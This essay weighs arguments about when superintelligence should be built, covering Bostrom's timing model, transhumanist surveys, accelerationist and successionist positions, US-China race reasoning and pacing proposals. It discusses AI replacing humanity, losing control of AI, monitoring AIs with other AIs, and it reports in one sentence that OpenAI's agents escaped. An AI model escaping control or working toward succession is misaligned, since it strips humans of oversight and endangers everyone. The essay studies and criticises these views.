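In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) begins with the roughly 170,000 people who die every day. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health, for instance by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. In response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

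Many transhumanists hope for better memories and quicker minds as well as medical advances. Some want to upload themselves, which means copying the workings of their brains into a computer that could keep backups. Vinge feared that superhuman minds would leave humans in the position animals are in now. Kurzweil's forecast that people will merge with their machines offers an answer, because the merged people would be among those superhuman minds. Bostrom's argument works even if superintelligence does no more than stop people ageing.

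In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives would be lost by delaying space settlement if future people count as much as living ones. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives. If advanced civilisations ran simulated minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. Anyone who thinks the world is better for containing more happy lives seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

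Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion and told utilitarians to concentrate on reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its prospects. He reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of a million years would waste only a small part of what they offer, while extinction would waste all of it. If humanity's future could last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

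But he made an exception for people with a person-affecting view, who count only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. A living person who dies of old age before the singularity gets nothing from it, however well it goes. Someone with this view must therefore weigh the danger of superintelligence against the deaths that happen while everyone waits. The 2026 paper does this weighing, and it is consistent with Bostrom's statement in 2003 that this view favours speed.

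### What does a year of delay cost?

Suppose a person has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, and superintelligence built today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it goes well, the person will live another *L* years on average, where *L* is very large.

Building it now gives the person 0.8 × *L* years on average. If everyone waits a year, the person has a 99 per cent chance of surviving that year and then faces a new risk, *p*. Their average is then 0.99 × (1 − *p*) × *L* years, ignoring the year of waiting, which is tiny compared with *L*. Waiting is better if 0.99 × (1 − *p*) is more than 0.8, so *p* must be below 19.2 per cent. A year's delay therefore has to cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

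The person should want to wait if safety researchers can reduce the risk to 15 per cent in that year, but should want superintelligence now if they can only reduce it to 19.5 per cent. Two transhumanists who both want to live as long as possible can therefore take opposite sides because they disagree about how fast safety research is progressing. This can happen even if they agree on how long the extended life would be, since *L* cancels out.

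Bostrom also uses his model to calculate how long to wait. He assumes that success would permanently give people the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, an average of 1,400 more years of life, and that each year of safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. The table uses a starting risk of 20 per cent. Its middle column comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the other two use the same formula with different death rates.

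| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Yearly chance of dying: 1% | Yearly chance of dying: 2.5% (Bostrom's figure) | Yearly chance of dying: 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Build now | Build now | Build now |
| 10% | Wait 8.6 years | Wait 8 months | Build now |
| 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 1.6 years |

People should wait longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If it is slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Age also matters. In a rich country, a person of about 80 has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year, and in two of the table's three rows that person should want superintelligence at once.

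Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent makes short delays look deadlier than they are. He derives it from an average of 40 years of life remaining and spreads the deaths evenly, as though a 20-year-old were as likely to die this year as an 80-year-old. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of humanity, so a one-year delay would mean less than a third as many deaths as he assumes. His 1 per cent column is closer to the truth for a short delay. In that column, if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay is more than eight years instead of eight months. The error shrinks over several decades, because the people alive today grow old.

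The people who decide when to launch AGI may also care more about themselves than about humanity. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble even for humanity, but that people who value only their own survival should accept a higher risk. A selfish developer might launch as soon as the odds were good enough for them. Binder concluded that spreading AI safety techniques might not always reduce the danger.

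### Can long lives be added up like this?

Bostrom's most quoted figure is the 97 per cent risk of death that a person who wants the highest life expectancy should accept from superintelligence. It comes from a simpler choice, between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average if it is never built, and 1,400 years if it is built and they survive. A 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, which is more than 40.

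Hardly anyone would accept a 97 per cent risk. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling the rest of their life and dying on the spot, so he tries versions in which later years count for less. In one, each year is worth about 3 per cent less than the year before. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 of today's years and the 40 years about 18, which lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives and future years counted in full, the limit would be 33 per cent.

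Some people would go further and say that about seventy years make a full life and that more would add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and admits that it would justify waiting much longer. He suspects that people hold it because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value more time, but little evidence about whether a person's 1,300th year would be worth as much as their 30th.

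Objections to valuing a long life by adding up its years rule out a gamble at 97 per cent risk far more easily than one at 20 per cent. A person who would rather never build superintelligence than face a 20 per cent risk must think the long, healthy life it could bring is worth less than 1.25 times the life they already expect, and few transhumanists think that. Transhumanists have a much better reason to refuse the gamble today if the risk will be lower in a few years.

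### Who gets to choose?

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. He is right that doing nothing isn't safe either. But a heart patient can choose whether to have the operation, whereas whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including healthy 20-year-olds who might refuse a risk that a dying 80-year-old would take.

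Averages hide this problem. Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk of death can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. Under his simplest model, it would then be better to kill 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years each, because their total of 4,200 years is more than the 4,000 that all hundred would otherwise have had. Most people would call that mass murder even if they knew the total was higher.

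Bostrom discusses the conflict between young and old, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, including the sick and the poor, would justify going faster. But weighing people's interests is different from asking for their consent. His defenders can reply that a delay also lacks consent, since it condemns people who would have taken the risk. That is a fair point, but medicine treats the two cases differently, since a surgeon needs permission to operate but not to wait.

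Counting future generations makes an even bigger difference. In the worked example, a year's delay had to cut the risk by 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. By Bostrom's 2003 figures, someone who gives future people equal weight should accept the same delay for a cut of one ten-millionth of a percentage point. Almost any useful safety work would cut the risk by at least that much, so this person should be willing to wait as long as waiting helps.

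*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) leaves out future people. Bostrom says he set them aside for later work, and he adds in the version he posted online that this work might never get done. In the online discussion, a critic objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply accepted this and described the person-affecting view as perhaps one caucus in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories each have some say. That is a reasonable defence of the paper as a study of one consideration, but it also means the paper's tolerance for high risks isn't advice about what to do when all considerations are included.

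The mathematician Olle Häggström was less forgiving in *Full speed ahead*, where he classed the paper as accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label fits the paper's arguments for speed better than it fits Bostrom's practical advice, which includes a pause.

### When would a pause help?

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would have developers move quickly until they are able to build AGI, then be ready to pause before releasing it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects a burst of safety progress lasting weeks or months, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. Under those assumptions, the best choice in his model is often to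 pause for a few months or years. In some cases it is also best to speed up beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

He is warier of an immediate pause. A pause too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to accept one when it mattered. Work could move to secret projects or less careful countries, and an exemption for national security could leave AI development to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban, so AI could advance suddenly when it ended. Governments might build an oppressive system of control to enforce the ban, or never lift it. Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 445* was that a pause might make sense at the very end but is risky.

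These dangers are all plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so his list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he also says that current leads amount to only a few months, which is a serious weakness in his plan. If an intelligence explosion begins, there could be very little time to pause, and a company might not recognise the right moment to stop until it had passed. Bostrom also allows for a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres are idle.

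Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, because most people could then expect to live that long. A transhumanist who expects medicine to slow ageing without superintelligence therefore has a selfish reason to be patient about AI.

### Transhumanists who reject the singularity

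Other transhumanists object to the whole way of thinking. The sociologist James Hughes, who co-founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) with Bostrom in 2005, speaks for the technoprogressives. They want the same technologies as other transhumanists, but they also want governments to make them safe and share them fairly. In 2013 Hughes surveyed the institute's audience, and 48 per cent of the more than 400 respondents called themselves technoprogressive.

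Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, reported that almost half of the respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent. A quarter supported transhumanism alone, and a third supported neither. A third of the transhumanists and 40 per cent of the technoprogressives were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism. Every leftist who wasn't a transhumanist was also indifferent or opposed to it, yet 58 per cent of the radical leftists supported it, compared with 45 per cent of everyone else. Hughes suggested that the idea of a sudden break leading to a new social order has long appealed to revolutionaries.

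The respondents chose to take part, and they followed an institute with its own political position, so the percentages don't describe transhumanists in general. They do show that even among people who knew both beliefs well, some held one without the other. Supporters of singularitarianism also disagreed about what they were supporting. Only 52 per cent of them expected new technologies to cause an abrupt worldwide upheaval by 2050, as did 31 per cent of the respondents who weren't singularitarians. In the next survey, reported in *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* (Hughes, 2017), the technoprogressives' share had grown to 54 per cent.

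Hughes took rapid advances in AI seriously, but he disliked the belief that a single sudden event would solve everything, which he compared to waiting for the Kingdom of Heaven. If superintelligence is about to abolish poverty and repair the climate, there seems little point in arguing about taxes or carbon emissions today, and he noticed that this suited wealthy libertarians such as the investor Peter Thiel. The comparison with religion doesn't show that the forecast is false, since a comforting belief can still be correct, but his political point doesn't depend on the comparison. If the change comes as a series of smaller shocks, voters and governments will have chances to influence it, and people who are waiting for a miracle will miss them. He also asked whether his fellow technoprogressives would support international police action against unsafe AI, given that similar efforts against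 other weapons had helped lead to the invasion of Iraq.

One might expect religious transhumanists to be more comfortable with a singularity that resembles the end times. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *2013 Member Survey Results Summary* (2014) counted 379 members, and the association has compared the singularity with the Millennium of Mormon teaching. But Lincoln Cannon, one of its founders, won't call himself a singularitarian. Cannon (2016), in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, objects that people use the word to imply that the singularity is bound to be good, or bound to happen. He thinks that it could be wonderful or horrible, and that people should act as though their choices matter because they may. He also rejects the indifference some enthusiasts show about whether humans have a place in the future. (His remaining reason is that the word is cumbersome.)

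Cannon wants humans themselves to become superintelligent and compassionate. He says that if the singularity means change people can't predict or control, living through one might be a sign that they had failed to stay in charge. For him, a good outcome could be that humans improve quickly enough that no singularity ever happens.

The British futurist David Wood has "singularitarian" printed on his business card, yet he agrees with Cannon about most of this. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, Wood says that AGI is possible, could arrive within a few decades, would be very hard to control, and could turn out dreadfully or wonderfully. He warns against assuming that a more intelligent machine would be kinder, because clever people aren't reliably good, an AI's idea of the best outcome might not include us, and its makers might build it badly or deliberately stop it from acting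 on its conscience. He thinks people have to deal with the danger before AGI exists, because afterwards they would have no more chance of regaining control than chimpanzees have of taking over from humans.

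## Why do accelerationists want it sooner?

Bostrom would hurry towards superintelligence but be ready to pause before releasing it. Few accelerationists plan for a pause, and they want speed for different reasons. Some believe that nobody can control technology, some think physics favours growth, some trust markets more than regulators, and some fear that China will win. Someone can hold one of these views and reject the rest.

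### A process nobody controls

The British philosopher Nick Land developed the oldest of these views in the 1990s at the University of Warwick. He started from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari described capitalism as a force that breaks up old customs and hierarchies, then partly rebuilds them by turning everything into goods for sale. In a passage scholars still argue about, they suggested speeding this process up instead of resisting it.

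Land treated capitalism and technology as one feedback loop. Profits pay for better machines, better machines bring more profit, and the loop continues whether or not anyone wants the result. He didn't claim that people would benefit. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in *Meltdown* (1994). In a 2017 essay he added that as the process speeds up, less time is left to make decisions, so institutions always react too late.

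In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) rejects this kind of fatalism. He thinks that technology follows money, but that regulations decide which uses make money. Governments have stopped profitable technologies before. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. Advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and enormous buildings, all of which governments can regulate.

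Land's defenders can reply, as Vinge did, that a country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. That may be true, but it turns his philosophy into a claim about international rivalry, which needs its own evidence. And if the process is unstoppable, it doesn't need anyone's help, so Land's view gives no reason to campaign for acceleration.

Land welcomes the outcome because he thinks a mind that reasons well enough will make becoming more intelligent its main goal, and he considers that goal better than any humans could give it. Many AI safety researchers instead hold the orthogonality thesis, which says that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, even a stupid one such as making paperclips. In *China, Acceleration, and Nick Land*, a March 2026 podcast episode, the physicist Steve Hsu discusses this dispute with Matt Southey, who wrote his doctoral thesis on Land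 and now works as an editor for an AI safety organisation. Land is right that intelligence helps with nearly any goal, so most capable systems would have a reason to seek more of it. But people who study medicine to get rich still want the money more than the knowledge, and a paperclip maximiser could likewise make itself more intelligent while keeping its original goal.

### Does physics favour growth?

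Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and quantum computing researcher, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022 with several other people, most of them anonymous. He posted as "Beff Jezos". The name parodies effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has produced many of the people who worry about AI. In *Wie KI-Bremser und Beschleuniger sich bekämpfen*, Brühl describes both movements as among Silicon Valley's wildest ideologies. Verdon and a co-founder, "Bayeslord", were still using pseudonyms when they debated AI safety on Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). Verdon now runs a company that develops AI chips, so he stands to profit from the faster AI development he advocates.

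The founders of e/acc base their argument on thermodynamics. Living things survive by taking in useful energy and giving off heat. The founders claim that the laws of physics favour arrangements of matter that do this better, which is why life appeared and why civilisations grow. Intelligence helps a civilisation find and use more energy, so they argue that the universe is biased towards larger and more intelligent civilisations. In their founding principles, they tell people to follow this "will of the universe", which today means building AI as fast as possible.

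The founders draw on the physicist Jeremy England, whose work rests on a well-established result. If a process gives off an amount of heat *Q* to surroundings at temperature *T*, it is e^(*Q*/*kT*) times as probable as the same process running backwards, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. When *Q* is ten times *kT*, the forward process is about 22,000 times as probable. A burning match gives off far more heat than this, so nobody will ever see the burning happen in reverse.

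But this formula compares a process only with its own reverse. We can't use it to predict which of two different processes will happen, so it doesn't show that matter tends toward whichever gives off more heat. England has suggested that matter with a steady supply of energy often does this, but that is a conjecture about only some systems. Evolution offers better support, since organisms that capture more energy can often leave more descendants. Even so, lichens and sloths have done well for millions of years by using very little energy.

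Even if the tendency were universal, it wouldn't follow that anyone should promote it. A tumour captures energy better than the healthy tissue around it, but that is no reason for doctors to help it grow. To conclude that people should promote the tendency, e/acc needs the further premise that capturing more energy is good, which physics can't establish.

The movement's supporters have two replies. One is that growth pays for nearly everything people value, such as medicine, leisure and art. This is a good argument, but it is about consequences, and economists could make it without mentioning thermodynamics. It also holds only while people receive the benefits. A superintelligence that covered the Earth with power stations and left no room for humans would capture far more energy than we do. The founding principles more or less openly allow for this outcome, since they express no particular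 loyalty to biological life.

The other reply is that societies that refuse to grow will lose out to societies that grow, so values hostile to growth will die out. That gives a society a reason to stay strong enough to survive, but not to build a machine that might displace every society, including the one that built it.

### Should AI replace humanity?

Successionists think AI may rightly take humanity's place, an outcome most people would regard as the most serious objection to e/acc. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" in 1988. The best-known successionist today is Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning.

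In a 2025 interview, Sutton predicted a succession in which power passes to AI or to enhanced humans. He gave four reasons: no government can decide for all of humanity, researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time acquire the most resources and power. He has also urged people to welcome the change, as parents may take pride in children who surpass them.

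The four reasons support at most a forecast, so the moral case depends on the comparison with children. Parents hope their children will outdo them, but they don't expect the children to kill them or seize their home. They also know that their children can feel, whereas nobody knows whether an AI would have any experiences. If it didn't, a galaxy full of brilliant machines might contain nobody for whom life was good or bad. Sutton's sympathisers reply that it would be wrong to keep a greater mind in permanent servitude. If so, that is also a reason not to build one until people know how to treat it.

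Successionism exposes an assumption in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which treats human extinction as the loss of everything the galaxies offer. If AIs replaced us and filled the galaxies with good lives of their own, much of that value would survive. The case for caution would then depend on how likely AIs are to have lives worth living, and on whether it matters that the lives are human. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, also criticizes Bostrom's reasoning, and argues that the risk of extinction doesn't exempt AI from the tools people use to judge housing policy or medical decisions.

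Few people defend succession, but many worry that AI companies will bring about something like it. Critics have begun to use "handoverism" for the plan to let AI take charge because it would run things better. Zvi Mowshowitz opposes this in *Being Against Handoverism*, but he thinks every plan to build superintelligence leads to a handover or something at least as bad. Boaz Barak of OpenAI hopes that people can stay in control by using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others. According to Mowshowitz, even Barak's plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, which accelerationists reject.

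### Do markets do better than regulators?

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which brought accelerationism to a much wider audience. He borrowed Land's picture of technology and markets as a single machine but presented it as a source of endless growth and abundance. He listed Land, Kurzweil and the founders of e/acc among his "patron saints" and named the precautionary principle and "tech ethics" among his enemies. He also wrote that preventing AI that would have saved lives is a form of murder. This repeats Bostrom's argument about the harm of delay but leaves out his estimate of the risk.

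One of his better arguments uses a figure from the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions create. The rest goes to everyone else, mostly through lower prices. If that holds for AI, the public has far more to lose from delay than the companies do. El Espectador's *La paradoja de frenar la IA* adds that the harm AI does appears in headlines, while nobody counts a drug arriving three years late as harm caused by regulation.

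The weakness is that companies may not bear most of the harm either. Suppose that releasing a new model would bring society benefits worth $1 trillion, of which the company keeps $20 billion. The release also has a 1 per cent chance of causing $200 trillion of damage, an average loss of $2 trillion. The company is worth $1 trillion and can't lose more than that, so its average loss is $10 billion. By releasing the model, it gains $10 billion on average while society loses $1 trillion. Markets work well when the people who take a risk also pay for the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on this scale.

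This is also a problem for an alternative to pacing that David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, proposed in September. Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets people sue companies for the damage their products do. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* debated the proposal. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent harms they could afford to pay for, but the company in the example releases the model even though it is already fully liable.

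A delay may also do less harm than Andreessen assumes. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building stronger models, people could still use today's to transform medicine and science. But some discoveries will presumably need better models, so a slowdown would still do some harm.

Andreessen and Sacks also claim that restraint concentrates power. Large companies can afford auditors, lawyers and outside evaluators, while new companies can't, so rules meant to control the large ones may protect them from competition. Economists have taken this danger seriously since George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to capture the agencies that regulate them.

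But fast development concentrates power too. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic have pulled so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up, and they did so under very light regulation. Training the best models costs more than almost any new company can raise. *The Accelerationist Playbook*, a critique from February 2026, argues that such competitive races lead to corporate domination. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms. California's 2025 frontier AI law applies its strictest duties only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Accelerationists are right to ask who gains from a rule, but the answer differs from one rule to another.

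### Must the United States win the race?

For governments, the most persuasive argument for speed is that a rival might otherwise reach the singularity first. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump refused. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes his reason, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter.

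The newspaper tests this reasoning against a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. In the model, two countries choose whether to race or pause. The results depend on how far ahead one country is, how large the winner's advantage would be, how much harm losing control of AI would cause, and how doubtful it is that the prize exists.

A simpler version with invented numbers shows why the winner's advantage matters so much. Losing control of AI would subtract 100 points from each country's score. The chance of that is 20 per cent if both countries race, 15 per cent if only one does, and zero if both pause. A country that races alone takes the prize from its rival. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the expected gains and losses from the prize cancel out. The table shows a country's average score.

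| Size of the prize | Rival pauses: score for pausing / racing | Rival races: score for pausing / racing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 / −12 | −18 / −20 | Pause, whatever the rival does |
| 10 | 0 / −5 | −25 / −20 | Do what the rival does |
| 30 | 0 / 15 | −45 / −20 | Race, whatever the rival does |

With a prize of 10, both countries would rather pause, but each will race if it distrusts the other. With a prize of 30, both race and score −20, although both would have scored 0 by pausing. Trump and Bessent describe a prize so large that only the bottom row applies. If they are right, the United States shouldn't pause alone. But both countries also gain most from an enforceable agreement in the bottom row, so the size of the prize can't be a reason to reject one.

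Supporters of the race answer that nobody could enforce such an agreement. The New Indian Express, which criticises the race, makes the same point. The 1963 test ban covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, and later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre training a better AI looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. On ModelTalk, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can even measure the frontier. This is a serious obstacle, but it rules out only agreements that rely on monitoring from outside. Countries could let inspectors into each other's largest data centres, as they have done with nuclear plants, if they feared the alternative enough.

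The argument also assumes that the winning country would control the superintelligence it built. If the system escaped, as OpenAI's agents did in July, it would matter little which country had built it.

The administration hasn't always acted as though everything depended on winning. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are well suited to training AI, to approved customers in China. Defenders say the sales keep China dependent on American technology. That would make sense in a long commercial rivalry, but the sales are an odd risk to take if the winner's lead will be permanent.

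Alberto quotes China's state-run Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The complaint has some basis, since the proposal would also tighten controls on chip exports. Alberto thinks China is far enough behind that the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

### Speeding up only the defences

A month after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a compromise called d/acc. The *d* stands mainly for "defensive", though he also uses it for "decentralised" and "democratic". Buterin shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology and their fear of concentrated power, but he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at about 10 per cent. He wants people to speed up technologies that make attacks harder, such as air filters and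 ultraviolet lamps that stop diseases spreading, software mathematically proved to be free of certain bugs, and tools that help people check what they read.

Many technologies help both attackers and defenders. An AI that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether to repair the flaws or to exploit them. Buterin can answer that defenders should get such tools some months before everyone else. Air filters and formally verified software are much more useful to defenders than to attackers, so the distinction between defensive and offensive technology works well in some fields.

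In January 2025 Buterin accepted that better defences might not be enough against a superintelligence and added two further measures. He would first make people legally liable for how they use, deploy or develop AI. If that failed, he would want the ability to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them afresh every week. An accelerationist will object that a global off switch is the greatest concentration of power imaginable. Buterin's design partly meets this objection, because the bodies would have to approve all the chips or none, so they couldn't use the switch against one country or company.

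Buterin and Verdon have argued about this in public. *Fear & Loathing in the Acceleration Lane* (2026), a hostile account of San Francisco's technology scene, mentions a "Vitalik vs Beff" event there on 4 March.

### How did they answer the calls for a slowdown?

When AI researchers published their open letter in July 2026, its opponents said they wanted AI to go fast. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz replied that the future these opponents describe is fast by historical standards but not all that fast. In other words, many people who oppose a slowdown expect something more like a very good industrial revolution, and aren't asking for a singularity. Their case for speed assumes that there won't be an intelligence explosion. If one did begin, some of them might want to slow it down.

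Verdon does take the larger possibilities seriously. His July 2026 interview with Hsu was for a documentary called *Machine God*. Hsu's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* has chapters that run from "Accelerate or Die" to the debate about a pause. One concerns the claim that "doomers" centralise power, and the longest, at nearly 23 minutes, covers the physics. Another sets AI doom against "hyperstition", a word from Land's circle for a fiction that comes true because people act on it. The idea suggests that people who keep predicting an AI disaster may help to cause it. Fear alone can ruin a sound bank by starting a run. But confidence doesn't fix a faulty safeguard, so the idea is much less plausible as an account of whether engineers can control a machine.

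Other technology enthusiasts took the opposite side. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, the writer Venkatesh Rao supported pacing in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". He hadn't joined the safety movement, and four days later he published an essay against effective altruists' approach to AI safety. Its subtitle joked that they had turned one problem into two.

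His slogan adapts a military saying that people who hurry make mistakes and finish later. The same can be true of AI. Over ten years, a company that runs at 80 per cent of full speed gets as far as one that runs at full speed but has to shut down for two years after an accident. The shutdown could also be permanent. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors within months and then gave up nuclear power. Accelerationists who expect accidents and a public backlash therefore have a selfish reason to accept limits, unless they think a rival will use the time to overtake. Those who think accidents are unlikely have no such reason.

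*Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, takes a similar position. The think tank usually wants technology to advance faster. Fist and Khan warn that a slowdown could delay cures and other benefits, but they want the government to prepare ways to pace automated AI research in case the danger proves real. They think good preparation might let AI advance faster and spread more widely than it does now.

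In *Failing the Future* in April, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, called the most extreme accelerationism "more luxury belief than policy platform", meaning roughly that people hold it for show and could not carry it out as a programme. He warned that politicians would stop AI progress if its supporters refused to deal with the risks that worry voters.

Nobody knows how many accelerationists there are. E/acc has no membership list, and people join by adding the label to their social media profiles, often under false names. Follower counts are a poor guide because they include critics and curious onlookers. Political spending is easier to track. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A fund that size can influence elections even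 if very few people share its donors' views, and some donors may only want lighter regulation for their companies.

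## Why do some people expect it and do nothing?

Passive watchers expect or half expect superhuman AI but make no attempt to hasten, shape or stop it. Some reason that if nobody can stop it, as Nick Land claims, opposing it is as pointless as promoting it. Others like where AI is heading, feel too small to affect it, or do nothing because it seems too distant or uncertain to bother with.

### Four reasons for doing nothing

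In *Elisabeth Kübler-Ross’ Five Stages of the Singularity*, the futurist blogger Danaylov (2011) applied the stages of grief (denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance) to the singularity. A person who reaches acceptance might say, "I can't fight progress; I may as well prepare for it." The scheme assumes the singularity is inevitable. Acceptance makes sense for someone who is certainly dying, but Danaylov counts asking whether people could wait and hold progress back as bargaining, which makes anyone who proposes a pause look like a patient who hasn't faced the facts.

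Some people think AI is mostly good and will arrive without their help. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque, comes close to this view in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, though she was talking about AI in general rather than a singularity. She called AI wonderful for certain applications and said that once the ball is rolling "it progresses fast on its own", so the speed didn't bother her. She also worried that AI could make people lazy and weaken their personal connections.

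Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, is more worried but does just as little. He told the same reporters that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, and he mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

The best-known version of the view that superhuman AI is too remote to worry about came from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. He said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Ng was building AI at the time, so he wasn't a passive watcher himself, but his comparison gave other people a reason to be one. The comparison is less persuasive now that some forecasters expect superintelligence in the 2030s.

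Uncertainty about the singularity is a better excuse for doing nothing than its distance in time. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who study science policy, once argued that predictability is "irrelevant" to preparing for the future. In their view, a society needs knowledge, an ability to learn, attention to the present and healthy institutions. They weren't recommending idleness, but a passive watcher could use their argument to justify waiting. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, replied that all of these depend on prediction, since lessons from the past are useful only if they will still apply. He added that distant events are sometimes easier to predict than near ones. For example, we may not know where a traveller will be an hour into her journey but still know that she will have arrived after five. An intelligence explosion might also leave little time to wait and adapt.

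These people would need different things to change their minds. Evidence that countries have held back other technologies might persuade someone who thinks AI is inevitable, but it wouldn't interest Opp, who isn't troubled by the speed. Theusch would need something useful to do.

### The argument from inevitability

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Superhuman AI is possible.
2. Someone will gain by building it.
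3. Nobody can stop everyone who might build it.
4. Therefore, someone will build it.

Many skeptics dispute the first premise, or doubt that anyone will manage it soon. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that believers have a lot to prove: that machine intelligence is feasible, that people would recognise it, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Only a prediction that superhuman AI will come soon requires exponential progress, since much slower progress could still produce it eventually.

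Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a careful version of that weaker claim. It holds that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones do. If everyone neglects a technology, general progress will eventually make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

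A passive watcher who relies on the conjecture can conclude little from it. It applies only if research continues, so a lasting collapse of civilisation or a worldwide end to research would make it irrelevant. It gives no dates, so a delay of two hundred years is consistent with it. It also concerns what people will be able to do, and Bostrom says that having a capability doesn't mean using it.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology that the laws of physics allow might be too difficult to develop, however long people worked on it. Or people might continue doing research but never develop a technology that they could have developed. Relinquishment advocates want the second to happen with superhuman AI, so citing the conjecture against them assumes that they will fail.

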